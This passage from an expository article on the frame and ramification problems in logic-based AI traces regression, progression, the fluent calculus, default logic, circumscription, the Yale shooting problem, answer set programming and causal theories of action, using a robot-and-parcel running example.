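| Holding(S2) | Go(A, B) = PickUp ∨ (Holding(S1) ∧ Go(A, B) ≠ Drop) | Holding(S1) |
| Holding(S1) | PickUp = PickUp ∨ … | True |
| Poss(Go(A, B), S1) | RobotAt(A, S1) | RobotAt(A, S1) |
| RobotAt(A, S1) | PickUp = Go(B, A) ∨ (RobotAt(A, S0) ∧ PickUp ≠ Go(A, B)) | RobotAt(A, S0) |
| Poss(PickUp, S0) | ¬Holding(S0) ∧ ∃x (RobotAt(x, S0) ∧ ParcelAt(x, S0)) | Already about S0 |

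The plan works if and only if, at the start, the robot is in A, its gripper is empty and the parcel is in the same room. All three conditions hold in S0. The successor state axioms for Holding and RobotAt(A) replace the two frame axioms used in the earlier proof.

The example also shows why Poss must be checked, because the two goal conditions regress to "true" wherever the parcel starts. Without the check, a robot in A would seem to pick up a parcel in B, which could only happen in a ghost situation. The condition for PickUp rules this out.

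Regression also shows which facts a plan doesn't depend on. The lamp isn't in the final condition, so if someone switches it on halfway through, the robot can carry on. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, used this idea to monitor plans during execution, in domains where some facts follow from others by rules. Their approximate regression finds conditions that are sufficient, but not always necessary, for the rest of the plan to work. It cut the number of variables the monitor had to check by up to 70%, and in several domains the monitor recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time.

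The disadvantage is that every new question has to be regressed all the way back to the start, and the formula can grow at each step. For example, asking whether the parcel is in B after Go(A, B) means asking whether, before the action, the robot was holding it or it was already in B, which involves two fluents instead of one. With many conditional effects and a long sequence of actions, the regressed formula can become too large to use.

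### Progression: moving the description forward

Progression means updating the description after each action and answering questions from the new version. This is easy with a complete list of facts. After PickUp, a program adds Holding and leaves everything else alone. Lin and Reiter, in *How to Progress a Database II*, interpreted STRIPS as a mechanism for computing progression. Schubert had already shown that explanation closure can justify the STRIPS policy of keeping unaffected facts without checking them, so a program that follows this policy can still be doing sound deduction.

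Progression is harder when the description is incomplete. Suppose the robot knows only that the lamp is on or it is holding the parcel, and it then toggles the lamp. If the lamp was on, it is now off, and if it was off, the robot was holding the parcel and still is. The new description is "the lamp is off or the robot is holding the parcel". We get it by combining the old description with the effects of Toggle and then forgetting the old value of LampOn, which keeps only what follows about the present whichever value it had.

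Two cases are enough for one lamp, but a single action can affect any number of objects. *On Action Theories with Iterable First-Order Progression* (Liu and Claßen, 2025) gives the example of a bomb that destroys everything nearby. To forget which objects were intact before the explosion, the new description may have to state that there is some set of objects that could have been the intact ones. This takes second-order logic, because first-order quantifiers range over objects rather than sets of objects.

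Lin and Reiter proved in 1997 that some progressions cannot be expressed in first-order logic. They also considered a simpler definition of progression that always gives a first-order result, but Vassos and Levesque (2013), in *How to progress a database III*, proved that this definition can lose information. The difficulty is therefore not just a side effect of the original definition.

Several kinds of theory do stay within first-order logic. Lin and Reiter identified theories whose initial description settles every question about S0, and theories in which the effects of actions don't depend on the situation. Vassos, Lakemeyer and Levesque showed in 2008 that the same holds for local-effect actions, which affect only objects that the action names, as moving block x from y to z does and exploding a bomb doesn't. They showed how to compute the new description only in a restricted class of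 cases, but Liu and Lakemeyer proved in *On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond* (2009) that a program can compute it for all local-effect actions. The robot's small world also stays within first-order logic, because its six fluents allow only finitely many cases.

An updated description may be expressible in first-order logic after one action but not after the next. Liu and Claßen showed that for some broader classes of actions, the updated description can lack the form the method requires, so the program can't apply the method again. They identified other classes for which the method works over any sequence of actions.

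Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, then examined how large the updated description becomes. Under reasonable assumptions, it grows only polynomially with the size of the theory for local-effect actions and two wider classes. The bound for local-effect actions includes a factor that doubles with each fact the action might affect, much as the lamp required two cases, but this factor is constant if the vocabulary is fixed. They consider progression more practical than regression because one update can be used to answer every later question.

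### The fluent calculus

Successor state axioms solve the representational frame problem but leave much of the inferential one unsolved, because a proof still has to track each fact separately through every intermediate situation.

Thielscher first considered turning the axioms round, with one for each action instead of one for each fluent. A single step can then update everything at once, but only if the initial description settles the value of every fluent. The fluent calculus removes this restriction. It gathers all the fluents that are true in a situation s into a single term, State(s), and joins them with the symbol ∘, which works like "and" (the order doesn't matter). A state update axiom describes how an action changes this term. If PickUp is possible in s, then

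State(do(PickUp, s)) = State(s) ∘ Holding

Going from A to B with the parcel also makes two fluents false:

State(do(Go(A, B), s)) ∘ RobotAt(A) ∘ ParcelAt(A) = State(s) ∘ RobotAt(B) ∘ ParcelAt(B)

There is no symbol for subtraction, so the equation adds the fluents that become false to the new state, on the left side. The new state together with these fluents equals the old state together with the fluents that become true. A further axiom prevents any fluent from occurring twice in a state, so the new state can't still contain RobotAt(A).

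Suppose the robot and the parcel start in A, the gripper is empty and nobody knows whether the lamp is on. The initial state is RobotAt(A) ∘ ParcelAt(A) ∘ z, where z stands for whatever else is true. After PickUp and Go(A, B), the state is RobotAt(B) ∘ ParcelAt(B) ∘ Holding ∘ z. Deriving this state takes two steps, neither of which requires inspecting z, so it would still take two steps if z contained facts about a hundred lamps.

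The equations also support reasoning from effects back to causes. In Thielscher's murder story, they imply that if the milk was not poisoned, the aunt is still alive after drinking the tea. Since she is dead, the milk must have been poisoned.

Thielscher proved that state update axioms express essentially the same information as successor state axioms, provided that actions are deterministic and can't have infinitely many effects. The conversion is mechanical, but it can produce exponentially more axioms than there were effects, because each combination of conditional effects needs its own axiom. If the robot could carry any selection of ten parcels, Go(A, B) might need 1,024 axioms. Thielscher considered this growth acceptable because actions usually have few effects compared with the number of fluents. If an action has open effects, such as a bomb explosion that destroys everything nearby,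 an update axiom can define those effects indirectly, but it then no longer solves the inferential problem for that action.

### Why Reiter wrote "sometimes"

Reiter calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's subtitle. In *Regression in Modal Logic*, Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak limit the basic method to deterministic actions without indirect effects. In *Explaining Explanation Closure*, Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1996) say that Haas, Schubert and Reiter all work with fully specified actions in serial worlds, where only one action happens at a time.

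State constraints can imply indirect effects that the effect axioms leave out. Suppose the parcel contains a letter, and a constraint requires the letter to be in the same room as the parcel at all times. None of the effect axioms mentions the letter, so the method produces a successor state axiom under which the letter never moves. After PickUp and Go(A, B), this axiom places the letter in A and the constraint places it in B, so the theory is inconsistent. The mistake was to treat the effect axioms as complete when the constraint implied further effects. The parcel's own movement avoids this problem only because it was already listed under both Go actions. Some constraints are harmless, such as the one that the robot is in exactly one room, which the axioms for RobotAt preserve if it holds at the start and the robot performs only possible actions. For constraints that do cause problems,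 Lespérance and colleagues point to later work by Lin and Reiter that builds the indirect effects into the successor state axioms.

Nondeterminism is a different obstacle. Suppose the lamp has a loose contact, so that toggling it when it is off sometimes turns it on and sometimes does nothing. No condition on the action and the earlier situation determines the outcome, so there is no correct γ⁺. Explanation closure still works because it requires only that nothing but Toggle could have changed the lamp. Schubert used a similar example in which a dropped object might break, depending on how fragile it is, and the closure axiom states only that anything that breaks was dropped. If nobody knows how fragile a cup is, the axioms imply neither that it breaks when dropped nor that it survives. But if it broke during some unknown action, they imply that the robot dropped it.

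The fluent calculus can represent uncertain outcomes directly, with an update axiom that gives two possible new states. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues distinguish two meanings that regression can then have. It can mean finding the states in which an action guarantees a result, or finding those from which the action might have led to it. For a deterministic action, both give the same states. If the action is a coin toss and the result is heads, no state guarantees the result, but every state could have led to it.

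Even in a deterministic world without indirect effects, someone has to decide that the list of effects is complete, and reasoning within the logic can't undo that decision. Suppose we discover that the robot drops the parcel whenever it toggles the lamp. Adding this as another effect axiom would contradict the old axiom for Holding, which implies that the robot keeps its grip. We can easily fix this by adding Toggle to γ⁻ and generating the axiom again, but we have to do it from outside the theory. Default solutions instead treat completeness as an assumption that the machine can retract through its own reasoning when it learns of a new effect.

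## Can a machine assume that nothing changes unless told otherwise?

If a machine assumes by default that the robot keeps its grip during Toggle, it can drop that conclusion when it learns otherwise, without anyone rewriting its axioms. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion.

### Default rules and extensions

The idea came from programming as much as from logic. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2006) traces it to 1967, when Erik Sandewall built an operator called "unless" into a program to address the qualification problem. The operator handled conditions that are usually false, such as the ceiling falling down. Sandewall proposed the first default rule for the frame problem at a workshop in 1971. Under the rule as restated in *On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978), an action leaves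 every relation as it was unless one can deduce otherwise. To show that a cube is still in its place after someone has painted a box blue, the program tries to prove that the cube is not there and, when it fails, concludes that the cube has stayed put.

"Unless one can deduce otherwise" is circular, however. What a program can deduce depends on which defaults it applies, and which defaults it may apply depends on what it can deduce. Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, deals with the circle. A default rule has the form

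α : M β / γ

and licenses the conclusion γ if α is established and β is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. The formula β is the rule's justification.

An extension is a set of sentences that a reasoner could accept. A set E is an extension if it contains exactly the sentences that follow from the axioms and the defaults whose justifications don't contradict E, with those defaults treated as ordinary rules of inference.

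A default theory can have several extensions. In the standard example, Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists by default, and Republicans by default are not. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other, because applying either rule blocks the other. Reiter pictured a reasoner who picks one extension and stays inside it until new information forces a change. On the stricter and more common reading, a sentence follows only if it belongs to every extension, so neither conclusion about Nixon's pacifism follows.

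Reiter's frame default, in the notation used for the robot, is

Holds(f, s) : M Holds(f, do(a, s)) / Holds(f, do(a, s))

If a fluent holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, the robot infers that it does. A second rule does the same for fluents that are false. These two general rules are meant to replace all the robot's frame axioms.

### Circumscription

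McCarthy's method, circumscription, leaves the language of classical logic alone and restricts attention to some of the models. The author of a theory uses a special predicate, Ab, for whatever is abnormal. The inertia axiom is then

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

where Ab(f, a, s) means that something about doing a in situation s stops f from holding. By itself this is useless, because nothing in the theory rules out abnormalities everywhere. Circumscription adds a second-order formula that keeps only the minimal models, those whose abnormalities nobody could reduce without violating the axioms. A conclusion follows if it is true in all of them. A model in which the lamp goes out during PickUp contains a pointless abnormality, so it drops out, and the theory entails that the lamp stays on.

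Minimal models are found by comparing sets of abnormalities by inclusion, not by size, although people often describe them as the models with the fewest abnormalities. A model with one abnormality is preferred to a model with two only if its one is among the two.

Both methods also help with the qualification problem. An author can write that PickUp results in Holding unless something is abnormal, and later add that a glued parcel is abnormal in this respect, without changing the original rule. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plain default logic has no way for one default to override another, so exceptions that are themselves defaults need a more complicated version with priorities.

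### The Yale shooting problem

For some years these proposals were mostly untested. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that logicians studied the formal properties of the systems while people with practical problems used defaults intuitively and hoped the logic would justify them. So they wrote down a very small problem and worked out what followed from it.

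A person, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and fires it at Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. Holds(Loaded, do(Load, s))
3. Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, do(Shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

Under these axioms, Fred is alive at the start, loading the gun makes it loaded, shooting him with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his being alive, and facts persist through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to them. No axiom mentions waiting, so the gun should stay loaded during the wait and Fred should be dead at the end.

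The axioms have a minimal model in which that happens, and a second one in which it doesn't.

| Situation | Intended course of events | Anomalous course of events |
|---|---|---|
| S0, the start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
| S1, after Load | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded |
| S2, after Wait | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is no longer loaded |
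| S3, after Shoot | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| The one break in inertia | Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) | Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) |

We get the intended course by starting at S0 and assuming at each step that whatever can be normal is normal. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, so by axiom 3 the shot is abnormal for Alive. We get the anomalous course by starting at the other end and assuming that the shot is normal for Alive. By the contrapositive of axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal for Loaded.

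Inertia fails exactly once in each story, and neither set of abnormalities includes the other, so both models are minimal. It follows only that Fred is alive or dead in S3. Adding an axiom that firing empties the gun wouldn't help. The intended story would then have two abnormalities and the other story one, but neither set would include the other, so both models would still be minimal.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic and in default logic, where they replaced circumscription with a rule that assumes nothing is abnormal when that assumption is consistent. The result also held when the situation calculus was replaced with a different representation of time.

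### What the example proved

We prefer the intended story because it delays abnormality for as long as possible. Hanks and McDermott argued that none of the three logics could express this preference, which made them "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning. Their deeper objection was that even if someone devised a more elaborate circumscription axiom that picked out the right model, the real theory of the reasoning would be the preference for late abnormalities. The axiom would only restate in formal terms conclusions that people had justified on other grounds. They wrote that nobody really wants to know what follows from circumscription axioms, which usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations".

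McCarthy had seen an earlier version of the paper and replied by message in January 1986. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), he agreed that the problem was important but was surprised by such general pessimism on so little evidence. He thought all three logics might work with revised axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects. He argued that proving logic cannot do something requires finding a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. This had happened once, when people realised that everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic and that everything they had called logic was monotonic. McCarthy also denied that having several minimal models is in itself a defect. In the Nixon case, circumscription rightly leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist, but it still allows the conclusion that he is conservative if Republicans normally are.

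A reviewer of the longer 1987 version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, similarly doubted that the axioms described the problem correctly and called the general conclusion "at best, unproved". By October 1986, McDermott had turned against the whole logicist programme, and McCarthy reported in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that the Stanford group had two new formalisms that solved "Fred's death". He added that McDermott might yet get lucky and find a problem that takes years to solve.

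It was easy to find a solution to the Yale shooting problem that correctly predicted Fred's death, but hard to find one that also worked for other scenarios.

### Preferring later changes

The obvious repair was to build the preference for late abnormalities into the logic. Yoav Shoham did this with a logic of chronological minimisation, later set out in *Chronological ignorance* (1988). Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, did it with a generalised form of circumscription. Kautz compares two models at the earliest moment when they differ in which facts end. If the facts that end at that moment in one model are a proper subset of those that end in the other, he prefers the first model, whatever happens afterwards. In the anomalous story the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, while in the intended one nothing ends until the shot, so this rule selects the intended story.

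Kautz then gave a counterexample to the method, now called the stolen car problem. You park your car in the morning and go to your office, reasonably assuming that the car stays where you left it. Later you learn that it is gone. A logic that prefers later changes entails that the car was there until the last possible instant before you found out, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after you parked. Kautz thought the method worked as often as it did because causes come before their effects. He also thought that reasoning about persistence needed a richer theory of causation.

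The same preference fails in a murder mystery from *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989). Someone fires a gun at Fred and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead, but we aren't told whether the gun was loaded. We would conclude that it was, but the logic puts the change as late as possible, so Fred survives the shot and dies during the wait without a cause. If we prefer early changes instead, Fred dies when the gun is fired, but it still doesn't follow that the gun was loaded.

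These examples all involve reasoning back from a later observation, which people do constantly. For this reason, McCarthy had already accepted giving priority to earlier events only as a "temporary expedient".

### Minimising causes

In the anomalous story the gun becomes unloaded without a cause. Lifschitz and Brian Haugh each proposed in 1987 to make causes explicit. The author writes

causes(Shoot, Alive, false)

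for the effect of a shot with a loaded gun, adds that no fluent changes without a cause, and minimises the predicate "causes" in place of Ab. Waiting has no listed effects, so it can't unload anything. The murder mystery also comes out right, according to Baker and Ginsberg, since a loaded gun is the only explanation of the death that doesn't require inventing a new causal rule.

Hanks and McDermott objected that nonmonotonic logic was supposed to let people write the frame axiom as they naturally think of it, and that these causal descriptions were not at all natural. This seems to me the weaker complaint against the method, since people readily talk about causes.

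More seriously, nobody can list every causal connection, because some follow from constraints. Suppose the theory also contains the fluent Dead, with the constraint that Fred is dead if and only if he is not alive. Shooting should then cause Dead as well, but in the version where someone first has to load the gun, Baker and Ginsberg found that minimising "causes" also allows a solution in which loading the gun kills Fred. They considered none of the proposed fixes fully satisfactory. Later work on causal theories dealt mostly with such indirect effects.

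### Minimising over states

Baker and Ginsberg instead blamed the way the Yale axioms attach abnormality to a situation, which is a history of actions. In the anomalous model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so the history in which someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun never occurs, and neither does the abnormality attached to it. Yet whether a shot is dangerous depends only on whether the gun is loaded, not on the actions that came before.

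They therefore attached abnormality to states, meaning combinations of fluent values, and added an axiom that every state has a corresponding situation. One of these states is "alive and loaded". Because a situation with those values must exist, shooting in that state is abnormal in every model, even if the story never reaches it. The anomalous model, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, still contains this abnormality and adds another, so it is no longer minimal. The approach handles the murder mystery for the same reason. If the gun was loaded, Fred's death adds no abnormality beyond the one already there, while any other explanation adds an extra one.

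Andrew Baker had reached a similar result with a different technique. His minimisation keeps what is true in each situation fixed and varies which situation an action leads to. Both versions depend on the axiom that supplies the extra situations. This axiom is easy to write for two fluents, but in general it must provide a situation for every *consistent* state and no others. According to a review of Baker's 1991 article, *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, the general axiom is a third-order formula. Baker and Ginsberg's version also requires the author to describe each state completely, a requirement they called fairly restrictive. The robot example has 12 states, but adding a hundred lamps would multiply that number by about 10³⁰.

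By this time researchers had collected many test stories, including the Stockholm Delivery, the Hiding Turkey and the Russian Turkey (Fred had become a turkey in many retellings). A method's success on one story was poor evidence that it would succeed on another, so Sandewall tried to assess methods more systematically. According to the *Handbook of Knowledge Representation*, Sandewall defined broad classes of reasoning problems and determined, for each way of preferring some models over others, the classes for which it gave exactly the intended conclusions.

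### Rules that run one way

The anomalous story depends on reading axiom 3 backwards, from "the shot was normal for Alive" to "the gun was not loaded". McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, an unfinished draft, traced Lifschitz's toy-block example to the same cause. Someone tries to put block A on block B and then B on block C. Each move normally succeeds, but nobody can move a block with something on top of it, so if the first move succeeds, the second fails. Circumscription also allows a model in which the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. The formula "if the first succeeds, the second doesn't" is logically equivalent to "they don't both succeed", in which the two moves are interchangeable, so no method based only on the models can distinguish them. McCarthy saw two possible solutions: taking account of which side of the arrow a formula is on, or using a notation that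 states causes explicitly.

Rules in the programming language Prolog already worked in only one direction, deriving the head from the body and never the reverse. McCarthy noticed that the blocks example gave the correct result when written that way.

Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes how this observation eventually rescued Reiter's rule. In 1987 the frame default seemed to have no future. Nobody had used it to describe a specific domain, no software seemed to exist for reasoning with defaults, and explanation closure appeared to make defaults unnecessary. The Yale example had also discredited it, although Hanks and McDermott had never tested it, since their version of the example in default logic used a default about Ab instead.

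Switching to the frame default would not have been enough to predict Fred's death. If the effect of shooting is still the classical formula "if the gun is loaded, Fred is not alive after the shot", we can apply the frame default to Alive first and conclude that Fred is still alive in S3. By contraposition, the gun was not loaded in S2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded, so the anomalous story is again an extension.

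The effect must also be written as a rule of inference that derives "Fred is not alive after the shot" from "the gun is loaded". This rule allows no derivation in the opposite direction. The anomalous set contains "the gun is not loaded in S2", but no rule derives that sentence, so the set is not an extension. Only the intended story is left. Hanks and McDermott were therefore wrong to diagnose an inherent incapacity in default logic. Their deeper complaint is harder to dismiss, since it took people who already knew the right answer to find the right way to write the axioms. But a one-way rule isn't specific to guns or time, and the same form works in other domains.

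### Answer set programming

In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux showed that Prolog rules with negation correspond to Reiter's defaults, which meant that Prolog was already a partial implementation of default logic. Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz then defined answer sets, which make the correspondence closer. Programming based on them is called answer set programming.

Its rules contain two kinds of negation. The formula ¬p means that p is false, and a program needs a reason to derive it, just as it does for p. The expression "not p" means only that the program has no way to derive p. We read an airline timetable in this second way, in an example from Reiter: if it lists no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, we conclude that there is none. The shooting story needs four rules:

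- holds(loaded, t+1) ← occurs(load, t)
- ¬holds(alive, t+1) ← occurs(shoot, t), holds(loaded, t)
- holds(f, t+1) ← holds(f, t), not ¬holds(f, t+1)
- ¬holds(f, t+1) ← ¬holds(f, t), not holds(f, t+1)

The last two rules are the frame default and its counterpart for fluents that are false. Under the frame default, if f holds at time t and the program cannot derive that f is false at t+1, then f holds at t+1. The facts of the example are that Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded at time 0, and that loading, waiting and shooting occur at times 0, 1 and 2. With these facts added, the program has a single answer set, in which the gun is loaded from time 1 and Fred is dead at time 3.

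Prolog can't handle every such program. Given the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", it loops until it runs out of memory. Answer set solvers, which borrow their search methods from programs for propositional logic, return both solutions, {p} and {q}. They can also find plans. If the programmer leaves open which actions occur and requires the goal to hold at the end, every answer set contains a plan.

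The stories about the past still need care. If we simply add "the car is not there at time 1000" as a fact, the inertia rule keeps the car in place until time 999, which is the conclusion Kautz rejected. Instead, we can include theft among the actions, leave open when it occurs, and use the observation as a constraint, a rule that eliminates every answer set in which the car is still there at time 1000. If there is one theft, it can then occur at any of the thousand earlier steps, and we cannot conclude which. The same method solves the murder mystery. If we leave open whether the gun was loaded and eliminate the answer sets in which Fred is alive at the end, the gun was loaded in all that remain.

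### The Space Shuttle

By 2001 the frame default was used in a program called the RCS/USA-Advisor. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, credits the program to Texas Tech University and the company United Space Alliance. The Reaction Control System was the equipment that manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in space, and the program checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre if several parts of that system had failed. One of the program's rules applies the frame default to wiring, so a wire is assumed to carry the same signal at the next step unless the program can derive that it doesn't.

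The builders could have used explanation closure and a solver for propositional logic, but Lifschitz explains that they didn't because indirect effects complicate explanation closure. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and everything else that happens follows from rules about how the system is put together. Explanation closure requires a list, made in advance, of everything that could change a given fluent, even indirectly. The frame default works without such a list. If the rules about the circuit imply that a signal has changed, the program can derive the change, which overrides the default assumption that the signal stays the same.

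## How can a machine work out the indirect effects of an action?

The Space Shuttle program used rules about the wiring to work out the indirect effects of flipping a switch. Solving the ramification problem means doing this in general, using facts about how parts of the world depend on each other. The obvious facts to use are state constraints, which are formulas that every possible state must satisfy. A constraint can imply that something else must change after an action, but it often doesn't determine what changes.

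### Direct and indirect effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the ramification problem to a 1987 thesis by J. J. Finger, but Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, says the thesis addressed a different question, which was how to use the logical consequences of a goal to narrow the search for a plan. Thielscher credits Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith with naming today's problem.

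An indirect effect happens in the same step as the action that produces it, and deciding where a step ends takes some judgment. In Thielscher's example, someone toggles a switch, a bulb goes out, a person in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Thielscher suggests that one step should cover whatever happens until someone has a chance to act again. If someone can catch the chair before it hits the television, the collision belongs to a later step.

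Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, used the example of a suitcase that is open if and only if both of its locks are open. Opening a lock is an action that directly affects that lock. When the second lock opens, the suitcase also opens as an indirect effect, without a separate action.

An author could list such effects by hand, but the lists can become very long. Suppose a main switch belongs to ten circuits, each of which also has its own switch and bulb. By Thielscher's formula, the two switching actions of the main switch require 2,048 laws if each law gives the complete outcome for one combination of switch positions. Conditional effects like those in the robot's table avoid this, since each bulb can have its own entry. But adding a dependency may still mean revising the entries for all the existing actions, whereas a constraint applies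 whatever the action was.

### What minimal change gets wrong

Suppose we delete the parcel's movement from the robot's table, so that the Go actions list only the robot's own change of room. We replace it with the constraint that if the robot is holding the parcel, the two are in the same room. If the robot is holding the parcel in A and goes to B, something else has to change, because the parcel can't both stay in A and remain in the robot's grip.

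Ginsberg and Smith looked for states that satisfy the direct effects and the constraints but otherwise differ as little as possible from the old state. Two states qualify here.

| | Intended outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | In B | In B |
| Parcel | In B | In A |
| Holding | True | False |
| Fluents changed besides the robot's location | ParcelAt(A), ParcelAt(B) | Holding |

Neither set of further changes contains the other, so a comparison by inclusion allows both states, and the program can't infer that the parcel is in B. Choosing the state with fewer changes is worse, because the program then infers that the robot has left the parcel behind, which takes one change instead of two. The count also depends on the choice of notation, since a single fluent for the parcel's location would have produced a tie.

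The suitcase has the same problem. If the left lock is open and someone opens the right one, the constraint holds if the suitcase opens or if the left lock snaps shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a car whose engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. Turning on the ignition should start the engine, but minimal change also allows what the encyclopedia calls a "Murphy's law" outcome, in which the engine stays off and the battery dies. In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) found three minimal outcomes of turning on a pump in a simplified power plant: water flows, the pump breaks, or the power supply breaks.

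All these unwanted outcomes come from contraposition. The formula "if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead, the engine is running" is logically equivalent to "if the ignition is on and the engine isn't running, the battery is dead". Both are true, and a mechanic can use the second to explain why a car won't start. But the dead battery causes the engine not to run, not the other way around. Classical logic can't distinguish equivalent formulas, so the direction of causation has to be represented some other way.

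### Ranking the fluents

One early remedy was to let some fluents change more readily than others. If ParcelAt changes more readily than Holding, the robot keeps its grip and the parcel moves with it. Likewise, the suitcase's state, open or closed, changes more readily than the state of its locks.

Thielscher showed that this gets difficult when a fluent has two roles. In one circuit, a bulb is lit if and only if switch 1 is up and switch 2 is closed. When switch 1 is down and switch 3 is closed, a relay activates and opens switch 2. Suppose switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, and someone closes switch 3. The relay should activate and open switch 2. But if all the switches have the same rank, a second outcome is also acceptable, in which switch 1 flips up by itself, the relay stays off and the bulb lights up.

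Switch 2 should stay as it is when the bulb could change instead, but it should change in response to the relay. Three ranks would solve this case, with switch 1 at the top, switch 2 and the relay below it, and the bulb at the bottom. But to find that ranking, an author would have to trace all the interactions in the circuit, which is much of the work that constraints were meant to save.

### Rules about causes

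Lin's solution was to put the missing direction into the language. The formula Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which the formula doesn't specify, causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. Lifschitz's earlier predicate "causes" connected actions to their effects. With Lin's predicate, one fact can also cause another:

Holds(LeftOpen, s) ∧ Holds(RightOpen, s) → Caused(SuitcaseOpen, true, s)

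Further axioms ensure that if something causes a fluent to have a value, the fluent has that value. The method keeps the set of caused facts as small as the direct effects and causal rules allow. It then applies inertia, so a fluent keeps its old value unless something causes it to have a particular value in the new situation.

Suppose again that the left lock is open and someone opens the right one. No rule lets us conclude that anything causes the left lock to be closed, so it stays open. Both locks are then open, which causes the suitcase to be open. We can still contrapose the rule and infer that if nothing causes the suitcase to be open, at least one lock is closed. But this inference doesn't give a cause for either lock to close, so it can't override inertia.

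The meaning of "Caused" is less clear. In *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, an online debate from 1998, Grünwald asked whether the open locks cause the suitcase to be open, or whether the cause is someone opening the locks. Grünwald preferred to model interventions, which set a fluent to a value, because it is usually clear whether one has occurred. Lifschitz replied with the philosopher John Searle's example that gravity, which isn't an event, causes a table to press on a rug. Grünwald accepted that interventions alone were too narrow in general, and noted that the two formalisms were almost the same mathematically.

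The distinction between an event and a standing condition can still change a prediction. Thielscher imagines hunting a turkey with a trapdoor. If the turkey is standing on the trapdoor when someone opens it, the turkey dies. But the turkey is too alert to walk onto a trapdoor that is already open, so luring it there should be impossible rather than fatal. The rule "if the turkey is at the trap and the trapdoor is open, this causes its death" can't distinguish the two cases. In Lin's notation, the rule can instead require that something causes the trapdoor to be open at that moment, while only requiring the turkey to be there.

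### Requiring a cause for every fact

*Causal Theories of Action and Change* (McCain and Turner, 1997) uses a simpler language whose laws have the form φ ⇒ ψ. Such a law means that if φ is true, then ψ has a cause, though φ need not be that cause. A set of these laws is called a causal theory. Under such a theory, every fact must have a cause, and everything with a cause must be true.

White (2006), in *McCain-Turner Theories*, defines exactly when an interpretation is causally explained. An interpretation M makes each fact at each time true or false. M is causally explained if it is the only interpretation that satisfies the right-hand sides of all the laws whose left-hand sides are true in M. A conclusion follows from the theory if it is true in every causally explained interpretation.

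For the suitcase, let 0 be the time before someone opens the right lock and 1 the time after. The main laws are:

- OpenRight₀ ⇒ RightOpen₁
- LeftOpen₁ ∧ RightOpen₁ ⇒ SuitcaseOpen₁
- ¬LeftOpen₁ ⇒ ¬SuitcaseOpen₁
- ¬RightOpen₁ ⇒ ¬SuitcaseOpen₁
- LeftOpen₀ ∧ LeftOpen₁ ⇒ LeftOpen₁

The last law expresses inertia, although it looks circular. If the left lock was open and still is, the theory requires no further cause for it to be open. Similar laws cover the other fluents and the case in which a fluent stays false. Laws such as LeftOpen₀ ⇒ LeftOpen₀ treat facts at time 0 and the choice of actions as having causes outside the theory.

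At time 0, the left lock is open, and the right lock and the suitcase are closed. The action adds RightOpen₁ to the collected formulas, so any explained interpretation must make it true, which leaves four candidates.

| Left lock at time 1 | Suitcase at time 1 | Collected formulas about time 1 | Causally explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | RightOpen₁, LeftOpen₁, SuitcaseOpen₁ | Yes |
| Closed | Closed | RightOpen₁, ¬SuitcaseOpen₁ | No, because nothing settles whether the left lock is open |
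| Open | Closed | RightOpen₁, LeftOpen₁, SuitcaseOpen₁, ¬SuitcaseOpen₁ | No, because the formulas contradict each other |
| Closed | Open | RightOpen₁, ¬SuitcaseOpen₁ | No, because the suitcase would have to be closed |

Minimal change accepted the second candidate. Here it fails because the left lock has closed without a cause.

The same definition handles both uses of the car rule. If the battery is fine at the start, turning on the ignition starts the engine, because nothing could have caused the battery to die. If we don't know the state of the battery, there are two explained interpretations. Either the battery was fine and the engine runs, or it was already dead and the engine stays off. If we then observe that the engine isn't running, only the second remains. The theory allows the mechanic's inference without predicting that turning the key will kill the battery.

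### Following a chain of effects

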